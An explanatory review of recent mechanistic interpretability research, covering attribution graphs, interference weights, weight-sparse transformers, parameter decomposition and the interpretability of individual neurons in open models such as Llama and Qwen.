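Researchers outside Anthropic can't inspect Claude's activations, so they must test the method on other models. *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) presents a software library for finding features, drawing attribution graphs and running interventions on models with public weights. People can also use it through a website without programming. The two lead developers were Anthropic fellows supervised by two of the original researchers, so the library makes replication possible but is not an independent test. Goodfire, an interpretability company, separately replicated circuit tracing on a simple mechanism.

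Training the transcoder takes the most compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training one for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on a single H100 processor, and one for the 9-billion-parameter version about 3,844 hours. They noted that separate transcoders or even ordinary neurons could also give useful graphs. Other researchers have since repeated the Dallas task with neurons in an open model.

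### One prompt and all prompts

An attribution graph describes the model near one input, much as a tangent approximates a curve near one point. The graph takes its attention patterns, error nodes and set of active features from the original prompt. A new prompt can change all three, so the graph may be inaccurate for that prompt, as a tangent can be far from the point where it was drawn.

Comparing graphs from many prompts only partly solves this. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a "say 'during'" feature active on all of them. They found none, because the transcoder had split this function across several more specific features. Two graphs can therefore show the same mechanism with different features, and researchers have to decide by eye whether to group those features.

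The transcoder's weights are the same for every prompt, so a general circuit might be easier to find there. The strength of the direct connection between two features, called a virtual weight, is the dot product of the vector that the earlier feature writes to the residual stream and the direction that the later feature reads. For two-digit addition, the researchers could make sense of most connections after restricting the weights to features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums. Features for 6 + 9 and for 7 + 8, for example, both fed into features for answers ending in 5.

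On unrestricted text, most of the connections were hard to understand. One reason is that virtual weights leave out information that attention moves between tokens. Another is interference between features. The three overlapping feature directions described earlier had dot products of −0.5, so writing one feature also changes the readout of the others, even if the model has no use for that connection. Millions of features share a language model's residual stream, which creates an enormous number of these accidental weights. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) says that avoiding them was the main reason Anthropic turned to attribution graphs.

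Ameisen and colleagues tried to filter out interference by giving more weight to connections between features that are often active together. If *V* is the virtual weight from feature *s* to feature *t*, the adjusted weight is

*V* × average(*a*ₛ*a*ₜ) / average(*a*ₜ)

This adjustment revealed connections that were easier to interpret, but it handles suppression badly. If one feature always prevents another from activating, the two are never active together, so the adjusted weight is zero even if the connection is important.

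### Removing interference weights

Researchers can identify and remove many interference weights in a very small model, but the remaining weights are still far too dense to interpret. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studied a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. The researchers replaced its MLP layer with a transcoder and calculated all of the roughly 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs.

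In the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", for example, the correct token after "IN" is "E", but the largest virtual weight from "IN" to the output promotes "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training data, so any effect this weight has makes the prediction worse.

The researchers measured each weight in two ways. Its effectiveness is how much it changes the output probabilities, and its helpfulness is how much the loss rises when they remove it. A harmful weight has negative helpfulness. For a weight *w* from a source with activation *s* to an output token with probability *p*, effectiveness is the average over the data of

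½*w*²*s*²*p*(1 − *p*)

A large weight can have almost no effect if the token is very improbable. With *s* = 1, a weight of 5 to a token with a one-in-a-million probability scores 0.0000125, while a weight of 1 to a token with a probability of 0.2 scores 0.08. When tokens were ranked by effectiveness, "utions" scored about a thousand times lower than the top continuations of "IN", and "E" rose to second place, behind "T".

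Turner and colleagues then removed the least effective weights from the whole model.

| Weights kept | Approximate number | Increase in loss, from 3.38 |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 30% | 99 million | 0.01 |
| 15% | 50 million | 0.07 |

Removing most of the weights does little damage, but the last row still has about 17 times as many weights as the original model has parameters. Keeping only 1% of the weights brought the number down to roughly the original model's size, but performance dropped sharply.

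Effectiveness is also an imperfect guide to helpfulness. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, but helpful and harmful ones were mixed together in the middle of the range. Measuring the helpfulness of every weight directly would have taken too much computation, even in this tiny model, so the researchers took a random sample of 7,765. Of these, 47.6% were helpful on average. Keeping about 2.4% of the weights might preserve 90% of the total helpfulness, but that is still about 8 million weights. This estimate also ignores how removing one weight changes the effect of another.

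Turner and colleagues doubt that a better filter would reduce the number much further. They think the problem is the choice of tokens and transcoder features as units, since the same network can have dense connections between one set of units and sparse connections between another.

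## Transformers with sparse weights and decomposed parameters

Turner and colleagues found dense connections between transcoder features even in a tiny model. Other researchers have looked for sparse connections in the weights themselves. Some train language models whose weights are nearly all zero, which leaves few connections to interpret. Others take an ordinary trained model and split its weights into simple parts, only a few of which matter on any given input.

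### Training a model with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was non-zero. Each neuron in an ordinary transformer reads from every entry, or channel, of the residual stream, so training can spread one concept over many channels and neurons. This is harder in a sparse model, where each neuron has only a few connections. Weights fixed at zero also cannot interfere with anything, a guarantee that *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* describes as the method's big advantage.

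Training starts with a dense model. After every update, the training procedure keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. The number of weights it keeps falls over the first half of training until it reaches the target number. A milder rule keeps only the largest quarter of the activations at each point in the network.

The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. To find the circuit for a task, they gave every node an on-off switch. A node is a neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or a place where a layer reads or writes a residual channel. Switching a node off fixes its activation at its average over the training data. They trained the switches to keep the task loss low with as few nodes on as possible, and looked for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right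 token a probability of about 86%.

### Closing a string and counting brackets

A Python string that opens with a double quotation mark must close with one, and likewise for single marks. The circuit that handles this has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and works as follows:

1. At the token that opens the string, one neuron in the first MLP layer is positive for either kind of mark. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
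2. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second neuron's signal as its value.
3. At the end of the string, the head's query is nearly constant, so the head attends to the token with the largest key, which is the opening mark. It copies the value from there. A positive value favours a double mark and a negative value a single one.

Suppose there are ten tokens, and the opening quotation mark has an attention score of 5 while the others score 0. Softmax then gives the opening mark about 94% of the attention. If its value is +1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, and the other tokens' values are 0, the head outputs +0.94 for a double mark and −0.94 for a single one.

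These nodes did the task almost perfectly with everything else fixed at its average. Across all 20 tasks, removing a circuit's nodes from an otherwise intact model severely damaged performance. Gao and colleagues also checked the claim that the query is constant. Replacing it with a constant on all the training data raised the loss by 0.000026, about 18% of the 0.000147 increase from removing the head's output. The two neurons and the head's channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses only nine of them. Only some of the nodes had the same meaning throughout the training data.

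A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and another uses a high average to detect a nested list. The average depends on the number of tokens as well as the number of brackets. Two open brackets among 10 tokens average 0.2, but two among 40 average 0.05, less than the 0.1 from one bracket among 10. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would mistake long nested lists for flat ones. It did, even without pruning, and so did dense models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment made the model mistake a flat list for a nested one.

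These predictions are better evidence than the pruning results because they concern the whole model on new inputs. But the bracket circuit is less tidy than the quotation-mark one. Its six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network. The researchers also left out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, with another 1,217 connections, after checking that they were largely redundant. They chose three circuits that looked simple and interpreted them by hand, which took about a day per circuit.

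Fixing the other nodes at their averages is a fairly lenient test. Gao and colleagues found it much harder to pass a stricter test, which replaces those nodes' values with activations from other real text. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026) replicates their main results but presents evidence that the pruned circuits do not reflect the model's "true computations".

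### The price of sparsity

For the same loss on ordinary code, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in dense ones. Making a model of fixed size sparser shrank its circuits further but made it worse at predicting code. Training for longer improved predictions but generally made the circuits larger. Making the model wider while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed both improved predictions and shrank the circuits. This suggests that bigger sparse models could be both capable and interpretable, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* still listed this scaling problem as unsolved in November 2026.

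Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as dense models of similar ability. This is largely because AI chips get most of their speed from units that multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros waste that capacity. An H100 processor can do about 989 trillion operations a second in those units, but only about 60 trillion in the general-purpose units that could skip the zeros. Better software would narrow the gap, but the researchers think sparse models can never match dense ones in efficiency.

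For now, these models are most useful for developing and testing methods of interpretation. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) proposes them as a controlled testbed. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models can be interpreted individually, which is not true of dense models.

### Bridges to ordinary models

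Gao and colleagues tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the two to correspond layer by layer, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. The training rewarded the sparse model for working in a hybrid, where one model runs the early layers and the other runs the rest.

They tested the bridges on a four-layer dense model. In the sparse model, they found the channel that records the type of quotation mark and changed its value from double to single. They translated this change across the bridge and applied it to the dense model, which became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

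The bridge therefore finds a direction in the dense model that influences the answer, but it does not show that the dense model computes the answer with the same circuit. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) gives some reason to doubt that it does. The researchers trained existing models, including GPT-2, further so that they used fewer attention connections. On tasks that involved identifying indirect objects and choosing a later year, the important parts of the sparse and original models overlapped more than chance would produce, but only partly. The researchers did not count this as a failure, because they wanted to reorganise the computation into something simpler. But it means that a circuit found in the sparse version may not accurately describe the original.

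### Splitting up existing weights

Parameter decomposition leaves the trained model as it is. It treats all the weights as one long vector and looks for a set of vectors, called components, that add up to it. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced the approach at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. They wanted three things from the components:

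- They should add up to the original weights.
- The model should need as few of them as possible on any one input.
- Each should be simple, involving few layers and few directions within each layer.

The earlier example of three features in two dimensions shows what a good answer looks like. The matrix that stores the features has their directions as its columns, and it splits into three parts:

[**w**₁ **w**₂ **w**₃] = [**w**₁ 0 0] + [0 **w**₂ 0] + [0 0 **w**₃]

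If only feature 1 is active, the first part gives the same readout as the whole matrix, so the other two parts are unnecessary for that input. Standard matrix factorization methods could find at most two parts here, because the space has only two dimensions.

Braun and colleagues' method estimated how much each component mattered for a given input, kept only the top few, and trained those to reproduce the original output. It also penalised complicated components and any difference between the sum of all the components and the original weights. In a toy network that stored 40 features in 10 dimensions, the components had almost exactly the right directions (an average cosine similarity of 0.996) but were about 6% too short. In another, which computed 100 functions with 50 neurons, the method found a component for each function, though some components also partly computed a second.

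The method could not be used on anything much larger. Every component was as big as the whole network, the results depended heavily on how many components the researchers chose to keep, and the estimates of importance were unreliable. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, addressed all three problems. They split each weight matrix **W** separately into subcomponents of the simplest possible kind:

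**W** ≈ Σ **u**ᵢ**v**ᵢᵀ

Subcomponent *i* measures how far the incoming activations point along **v**ᵢ and writes that amount in the direction **u**ᵢ. Specifying one subcomponent of a matrix with 768 rows and columns takes 1,536 numbers, compared with 589,824 for the full matrix.

A second network predicts how important each subcomponent is on each input, as a number *g* between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies the subcomponent by

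*g* + (1 − *g*)*r*

where *r* is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with *g* = 1 always stays at full strength, while one with *g* = 0 can have any strength at all. Training requires the output to stay the same whatever the random numbers are, and a penalty pushes every *g* towards zero. The method recovered the known mechanisms in all the toy networks the researchers tried, including two that had been very hard to decompose before.

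### Removing parts in the worst combination

The random strengths matter because parts can cancel each other out. Suppose one part adds 2 to a logit and another subtracts 2. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so a test that only removes them together would classify both as unimportant, even though removing either one alone changes the logit by 2.

In a larger model, random trials can easily miss the most damaging combinations, so Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) searched for them deliberately in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), adjusts the strengths of the supposedly unimportant subcomponents to do as much damage as possible, then trains the decomposition to withstand it. The same strengths must apply to many texts at once, because otherwise the search could add up tiny amounts of interference on a single text until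 they changed the answer.

VPD also discourages subcomponents that combine two unrelated functions. It adds a penalty for each subcomponent of about *n* log₂(1 + *n*), where *n* is the number of tokens on which the subcomponent matters. The penalty is about 1,530 for one subcomponent that matters on 200 tokens and about 1,332 in total for two that matter on 100 each, so splitting the subcomponent lowers the total penalty.

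The researchers, half of them at Goodfire, applied VPD to a four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model trained on ordinary text. They decomposed the 28 million parameters outside the embedding. They allowed for 38,912 subcomponents, but only 9,972 were live at the end of training. On average, 205 mattered at each token.

When VPD was given room for four times as many subcomponents, the number of live ones hardly changed, whereas the number of transcoder features for the same model grew almost in proportion to dictionary size. VPD therefore seems to avoid the feature splitting that makes it hard to tell which dictionary is right.

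But the decomposition is far from exact. The last column of the table below gives the share of the original training compute needed to train a model as good as the decomposed one.

| Subcomponents in use | Loss | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All, at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important ones at full strength, others at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
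| Only those with some importance | 2.94 | 12% |

OpenAI's sparse autoencoder for GPT-4 scored 10% on this measure while replacing only one layer, so 12% for replacing every layer is respectable, though the models are too different for a close comparison. The decomposition does much worse in the worst case. After 20 steps of searching for damaging strengths, the output diverged from the original by 0.83, and after 160 steps by 25.3. A model that gave every token in the vocabulary the same probability would diverge by at most 10.8. Bushnaq and colleagues aren't aiming for complete resistance to this search, since even a good decomposition has some interference to exploit, but they don't know how much resistance is enough.

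### A pronoun and a bracket

Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with probability 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues found 150 subcomponents responsible for this prediction across the three words, and traced the two strongest paths. One carries the information that a princess is female from "princess" to "lost", through attention in the last layer. Removing a single subcomponent on this path changed the model's top prediction to "his". The other path starts from the verb and raises the probability of a pronoun.

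When the researchers repeated the search without requiring resistance to damaging combinations, only six subcomponents remained, on nearly the same two paths. By themselves, these six predicted "her" with a probability of 0.895, higher than the full model. They also worked for "The lady lost". But a short search over the strengths of the other subcomponents found a combination that reduced the probability to below 0.0005. In the full model, some other parts make different words more likely, and further parts are needed to counteract them.

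Any pruned circuit could plausibly look better than it is for this reason. The quotation-mark circuit had 12 nodes and passed a test that held everything else at its average, with no search for damaging combinations. It may be that small because the model was trained to have few connections. But its size is not comparable with the 150 subcomponents here, and a comparison with the six is fairer. Bushnaq and colleagues think the problem affects much of circuit-finding research.

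Even the 150 subcomponents do not fully account for the prediction, since a damaging combination of the remaining ones still lowered the probability of "her" to 0.443. The researchers did not try to understand the whole graph. For "The prince lost", 95 of the 150 appeared again in the same positions. The six-part circuit for "his" also predicted "his" when the researchers ran it on the princess sentence, which suggests that the model uses male pronouns by default.

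In a second example, the model closes an angle bracket after "< u , v". The graph for this prediction has 158 subcomponents, many of them devoted to brackets and similar symbols. Removing two subcomponents from the MLP layers lowered the probability of the correct bracket from 0.547 to 0.046 and shifted the model's predictions towards other closing symbols, which suggests that the model still detected an open symbol but could not identify which one.

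VPD also applies to attention, which transcoders leave unexplained. One subcomponent of the query weights and one of the key weights produce most of the model's attention to recent tokens. Both are spread over several heads in the layer, so studying only the best "previous-token head" would miss part of the mechanism. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing most others had little effect.

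To test whether they could control the model's behavior, the researchers rewrote one subcomponent so that the model would complete emoticons with a surprised face. The edit worked, but fine-tuning on 947 examples also worked and had fewer side effects. The researchers had also chosen this task because the model had subcomponents devoted to it.

### What a frontier model would require

Gao and colleagues do not expect anyone to train a frontier model with sparse weights. They suggest building a series of sparse models up to the level of GPT-3 and looking for patterns that recur in ordinary models. This would help only if sparse and dense models solve problems in similar ways, and the shared weakness on long lists is one encouraging case. They also suggest bridging a sparse model to a frontier model on a narrow range of text, such as text involving deception or refusals. That would take less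 compute, but researchers would have to show that the two models use the same steps, which the experiments so far have not done. Gao and colleagues also accept that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

Parameter decomposition does not require checking whether two models match, because its parts add up to the weights of the model under study. Its challenge is scaling to larger models. Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, is about a thousand times larger than the model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed. Based on the dimensions they report, the network that predicts which subcomponents matter has roughly 540 million parameters, about eight times as many as the model being decomposed. They expect larger models to need larger versions of this network, and if the ratio stayed the same, decomposing a frontier model would take a prohibitive amount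 of compute. Decomposing a model only for a chosen subset of text might take less. Even so, in *Linkpost: Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq and colleagues call the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale to models people care about".

Listing a model's parts also does not yet explain how the model works. The graphs show how strongly one subcomponent influenced another on a particular prompt, as Anthropic's attribution graphs do, but nobody could compute the model's output from them. To make that possible, researchers would have to describe how subcomponents combine inside the non-linear MLP neurons, which Bushnaq and colleagues have only begun to study. Researchers would also need to automate the interpretation, since a three-word prompt already involves 150 parts.

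One reader of the post questioned whether VPD could isolate a mechanism for sustained deception. VPD separates mechanisms by finding inputs on which they are not needed, and a deception mechanism might be active on a large share of tokens. According to a reply to the post, VPD did find the previous-token mechanism, which is active almost everywhere, but it would have trouble separating several circuits in the same layer if the model used all of them on every token.

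## Neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B

Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and parameter decomposition all replace a language model's neurons with other units, because researchers had come to see neurons as too entangled to interpret. During 2026, several groups studied neurons again and found them far more interpretable than expected. Their results are the best recent evidence that large models can be reverse-engineered. They have also reopened the question of whether superposition, the storage of more features than there are dimensions, affects neurons at all.

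### Small circuits of neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argued that earlier researchers had compared sparse autoencoders with the wrong "neurons". They had used the individual coordinates of an MLP layer's output. The neurons' own activations come one step earlier, at the non-linear function, and are more likely to be individually meaningful.

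The researchers, from Stanford University and the AI research organisation Transluce, compared neuron activations with output coordinates on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should give "have" a higher logit than "has". For each of four sentence patterns, they ranked the units by their contribution to this difference on 300 pairs of sentences. They then kept the top units, fixed the rest at their average values and tested the result on 40 new pairs. Circuits of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates.

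The method of ranking neurons also mattered. Removing each neuron separately would take far too many runs, so researchers estimate its contribution from a gradient, the rate at which the logit difference changes with the neuron's activation. They multiply this gradient by the difference in the neuron's activation between the original sentence and a version with the subject switched from plural to singular, or the reverse.

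Multiplying an input by the gradient can misestimate a function's output when the function is curved. SiLU, a common activation function, turns an input of 3 into 2.86, but its slope there is 1.088, which gives an estimate of 3 × 1.088 = 3.26. Arora and colleagues avoided this error with a method called RelP. SiLU multiplies its input by a factor that depends on the input, here 0.953, and RelP treats that factor as a constant, so its estimate is 3 × 0.953 = 2.86, the true output. RelP also holds attention patterns and rescaling factors fixed, as Anthropic's attribution graphs do. It scores every neuron in one backward pass through the model, whereas the usual method needed ten in this experiment.

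With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on two tests. The neurons alone reproduced the model's preference for the right verb, and the model lost that preference without them. Circuits of sparse autoencoder features were about the same size, but autoencoders leave a reconstruction error that neurons don't have.

But a list of 200 neurons doesn't show how they work together. The candidates were all MLP neurons, so the circuit leaves out what the attention layers do. When Arora and colleagues also pruned the connections among the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to recover just over 80% of the preference.

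They then repeated the Dallas task, which Anthropic had traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku with transcoder features. They used RelP to find 257 neurons that helped produce "Austin" in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. They picked 23 of these with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into the six groups of the Haiku graph: Dallas, Texas, state, capital, "say a capital" and "say Austin". Rescaling any group except "state" changed the model's top answer. For instance, when they suppressed the Texas neurons, the model answered with the capitals of other states.

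The researchers already knew the six groups when they chose 23 of the 257 neurons, which makes the match between the two models less striking. Some labels are also imprecise. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the three "say Austin" neurons responds to words ending in "un".

A test on all 50 questions in their dataset is better evidence. A single neuron in layer 23 fires on the word "is" in sentences about state capitals. They could switch the top answer from the capital to the state (for example, from "Austin" to "Texas") on most of the questions by changing only this neuron's activation, within a range from zero to twice its normal value.

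### The gated neuron

Llama, Qwen and most other current models use gated neurons, which are more complicated than a weighted sum followed by a ReLU. A gated neuron takes two weighted sums of the residual stream **x**, called the gate and the up value, and multiplies them after passing the gate through SiLU:

activation = SiLU(**g** · **x**) × (**u** · **x**), where SiLU(*z*) = *z* / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero. It never goes below about −0.28.

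| Gate | Up value | SiLU of the gate | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2.86 | 5.72 |
| 3 | −2 | 2.86 | −5.72 |
| −3 | 2 | −0.14 | −0.28 |
| −3 | −2 | −0.14 | 0.28 |

The neuron multiplies one fixed vector by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream. When the gate is open, the neuron can therefore push the stream strongly in either of two opposite directions, depending on the sign of the up value. Researchers call the positive and negative activations the neuron's two poles. Different texts may trigger each pole, and a description based only on positive activations could miss half of what the neuron does, so researchers often describe the poles separately.

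The multiplication also complicates tracing. In the first row, both factors are needed to produce 5.72, and an ordinary gradient would assign the full 5.72 to each. RelP halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two signals, so the credits for the two factors add up to 5.72.

### Removing 92% of the activations

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study from Goodfire, examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba. The model has 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for any one token. Each MLP layer contains many small networks called experts. A router selects a few of them for each token, and a shared expert runs for every token.

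For each token and layer, the researchers kept the 320 strongest activations among the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They also found that neurons have most of their influence on the rest of the model when their activations are in the top or bottom 3% of their range.

A 2.9% rise in loss may be more damaging than it sounds. In the four-layer model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, a rise of 0.4% was equivalent to losing 18% of the training compute, and a rise of 4.8% was equivalent to losing 73%. The equivalent figures for Qwen will be different, but small changes in loss can correspond to large differences in ability. Damage to a rare behaviour can also have little effect on the average loss. If a behaviour affects one token in 10,000 and the ablation raises the loss on that token by 5, the average rises by 0.0005.

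Some weak activations seem to matter. Tigges and colleagues describe restoring the model's reasoning with "double-negative" activations, which occur when the gate and up values are both negative, as in the last row of the table. These activations are usually weak because SiLU turns any negative gate value into a small number.

The result also came from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) kept the 2.9% limit and measured how many neurons 23 open models needed on each token to stay within it. In all four families of models without experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number needed rose, because the larger models have so many more neurons.

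| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The Goodfire figure also excludes the shared expert, which the researchers left untouched. When inneratom-ai included the shared expert, the same rule kept about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together was more efficient, but the model still needed 12% of them.

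These numbers are hard to compare with the 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement, because that circuit only has to preserve one choice between two verbs, while the neurons in the table have to preserve the model's predictions on text in general. Sparsity makes a narrow behaviour easier to study, but a complete account of even one token in the largest Gemma model would involve hundreds of thousands of neurons.

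### Roles and descriptions

Tigges and colleagues study a neuron through the circuits it takes part in, whereas researchers used to judge it mainly by the texts that activate it. For each text, they trace which earlier neurons drove the activation and which later neurons it affected. They then group similar circuits into modes, so two texts share a mode if the neuron plays the same role in both. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. For example, one neuron's main mode is for Colorado, but it also has a rare mode for tornadoes.

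AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a short description of each. The researchers tested whether another model could use the descriptions to predict what the neurons would do:

- **Detection.** Given a description and a passage, the model judged whether the neuron would fire. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation.** The model predicted the neuron's activation token by token. The researchers removed the neuron, put the predictions in its place and measured how much of the damage this repaired. For strong activations, the answer was 73% of the amount that could be repaired.
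- **Writing new text.** The model wrote passages that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

Detection against random text is an easy test because random passages rarely mention Colorado, so a description as vague as "places in the western United States" would do almost as well as an exact one. Simulation is much harder because it requires predicting how strongly the neuron activates at each token. Suppose removing a neuron raises the loss by 0.010 and the best possible repair recovers 0.008. A score of 73% would then mean that simulated activations recover about 0.0058. This is good evidence about the strong activations of one neuron at a time, but it doesn't show that the model would still work if simulated activations replaced thousands of neurons at once.

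A careful reader can find a pattern in almost anything, so these results need a control. Tigges and colleagues include baselines that replace single neurons with random directions in activation space, each of which mixes the activations of many neurons. If these mixtures had roles as few and as clear as those of single neurons, there would be no reason to prefer neurons as the units of analysis.

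Neurons in the experts need a second control because they receive only the tokens that the router sends to their expert. A neuron may therefore look specialised just because the router has already sorted the text. inneratom-ai checked this in two other mixture-of-experts models by sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router. The neurons looked almost as selective, which suggests that much of their apparent selectivity in those two models came from the router's sorting. The result may not apply to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

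### The founding examples of superposition

If neurons are readable, the ones that had seemed to mix unrelated things need another explanation. Cammarata, one of the Goodfire authors, offered one as a working hypothesis in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from October 2026. The essay starts with the image network InceptionV1, where Cammarata and Olah found the original examples of superposition.

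The most famous example was a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article on the dispute, Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape shared by both. The other example was a car detector whose signal seemed to spread over dog neurons. The researchers had assumed that the network was storing the car signal there for later neurons to recover, but Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination. This was the only such circuit they published, and Cammarata knows of no other.

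InceptionV1's last layer had also seemed almost completely unreadable. Cammarata blames weak tools and architectural problems that made the later layers overflow. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them all readable. The smaller versions had coarser neurons, such as one for cars in general, while the larger ones had separate neurons for many kinds of car. Under superposition, a network short of neurons should instead start to combine unrelated things.

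Cammarata instead attributes most of the remaining mixed neurons to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron acquires related meanings during training. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy". It came to detect "diy" and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step was small, but someone who saw only the finished neuron would find a strange mixture of a letter pair and a phrase.

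Under superposition, a network could combine features in many almost equally good ways, so researchers trying to reverse-engineer it can infer little about a neuron's other meanings from one of them. Under recursive generalization, the meanings have a shared history that researchers can look for. But people can link almost any two concepts by a chain of associations after the fact, so the most convincing test is to follow neurons through training. Cammarata did this with the least readable neurons in a retrained InceptionV1 and found that they spread into neighbouring concepts.

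In the essay's preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues gave the median neuron in their one-layer model a score of 0 out of 14, and an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. The models, tools and criteria have changed since then, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement comes from the neurons.

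The 90% figure also depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata's Titanic neuron responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. These may be separate concepts or offshoots of one, and their number grows as researchers include weaker activations. Some of the neuron's apparently unrelated activations turned out to predict that the next word was "boat", which an analysis tool had missed because it looked only at earlier words. Cammarata accepts that the figure depends on such choices and says that early reviewers wanted a rough number. Cammarata thinks it is more important to ask why a neuron combines the things it does. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test the 90% claim.

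### Superposition in the residual stream

Superposition could still occur in a language model even if we reject the old examples. The case for it is much stronger in the residual stream than in the neurons. In a model with 80 layers, each with four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, 320 neurons write to the stream per dimension, so their output vectors cannot all be at right angles to one another.

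Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, accepts something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons of a well-trained model that is close to full capacity. Linsefors gives four reasons:

1. Superposition everywhere would create too much noise from interference.
2. The residual stream has a much greater need for compression.
3. Correcting the resulting errors would probably cost more than it is worth.
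4. Bushnaq and colleagues' parameter decomposition found fewer live subcomponents in the MLP layers than there are neurons.

The last reason is the most direct evidence, but it comes from a 67-million-parameter model. The method also penalises using many subcomponents, and its decomposition lost a good deal of the model's performance. Some of the missing subcomponents may exist in the model without the decomposition having captured them.

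An earlier paper, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, found contrary evidence. It used probes to look for more than 100 features in seven language models, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters. Early layers represented many features in superposition, through combinations of a few neurons, while middle layers seemed to have dedicated neurons for higher-level features of the context. Superposition may therefore vary by layer, and an average over the whole model could hide the difference.

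Even if a network has no superposition, its neurons may not be readable, because a neuron can have several meanings without superposition. The earlier example of two features rotated by 45 degrees was one such case. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes two others. The network may represent features non-linearly, or it may represent things by composition, without separate features.

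### What neurons write

Most earlier descriptions of neurons were about what makes them fire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's programme for visiting researchers, looked at what neurons add to the residual stream. It used a tool called the Jacobian lens to translate the neurons' output vectors into words.

One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fires on texts about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on texts about John, the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases its activation is negative, so it subtracts its fixed vector, which makes the token "John" more likely. Despite this shared effect, the neuron looks clearly polysemantic when judged only by its inputs. An automated description of when it fires did not mention John.

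Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, although a neuron can still do different things in different contexts. They also moved neurons' outputs from one layer to another and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. If each layer encoded meaning differently, researchers would have to translate between layers before they could connect neurons into circuits.

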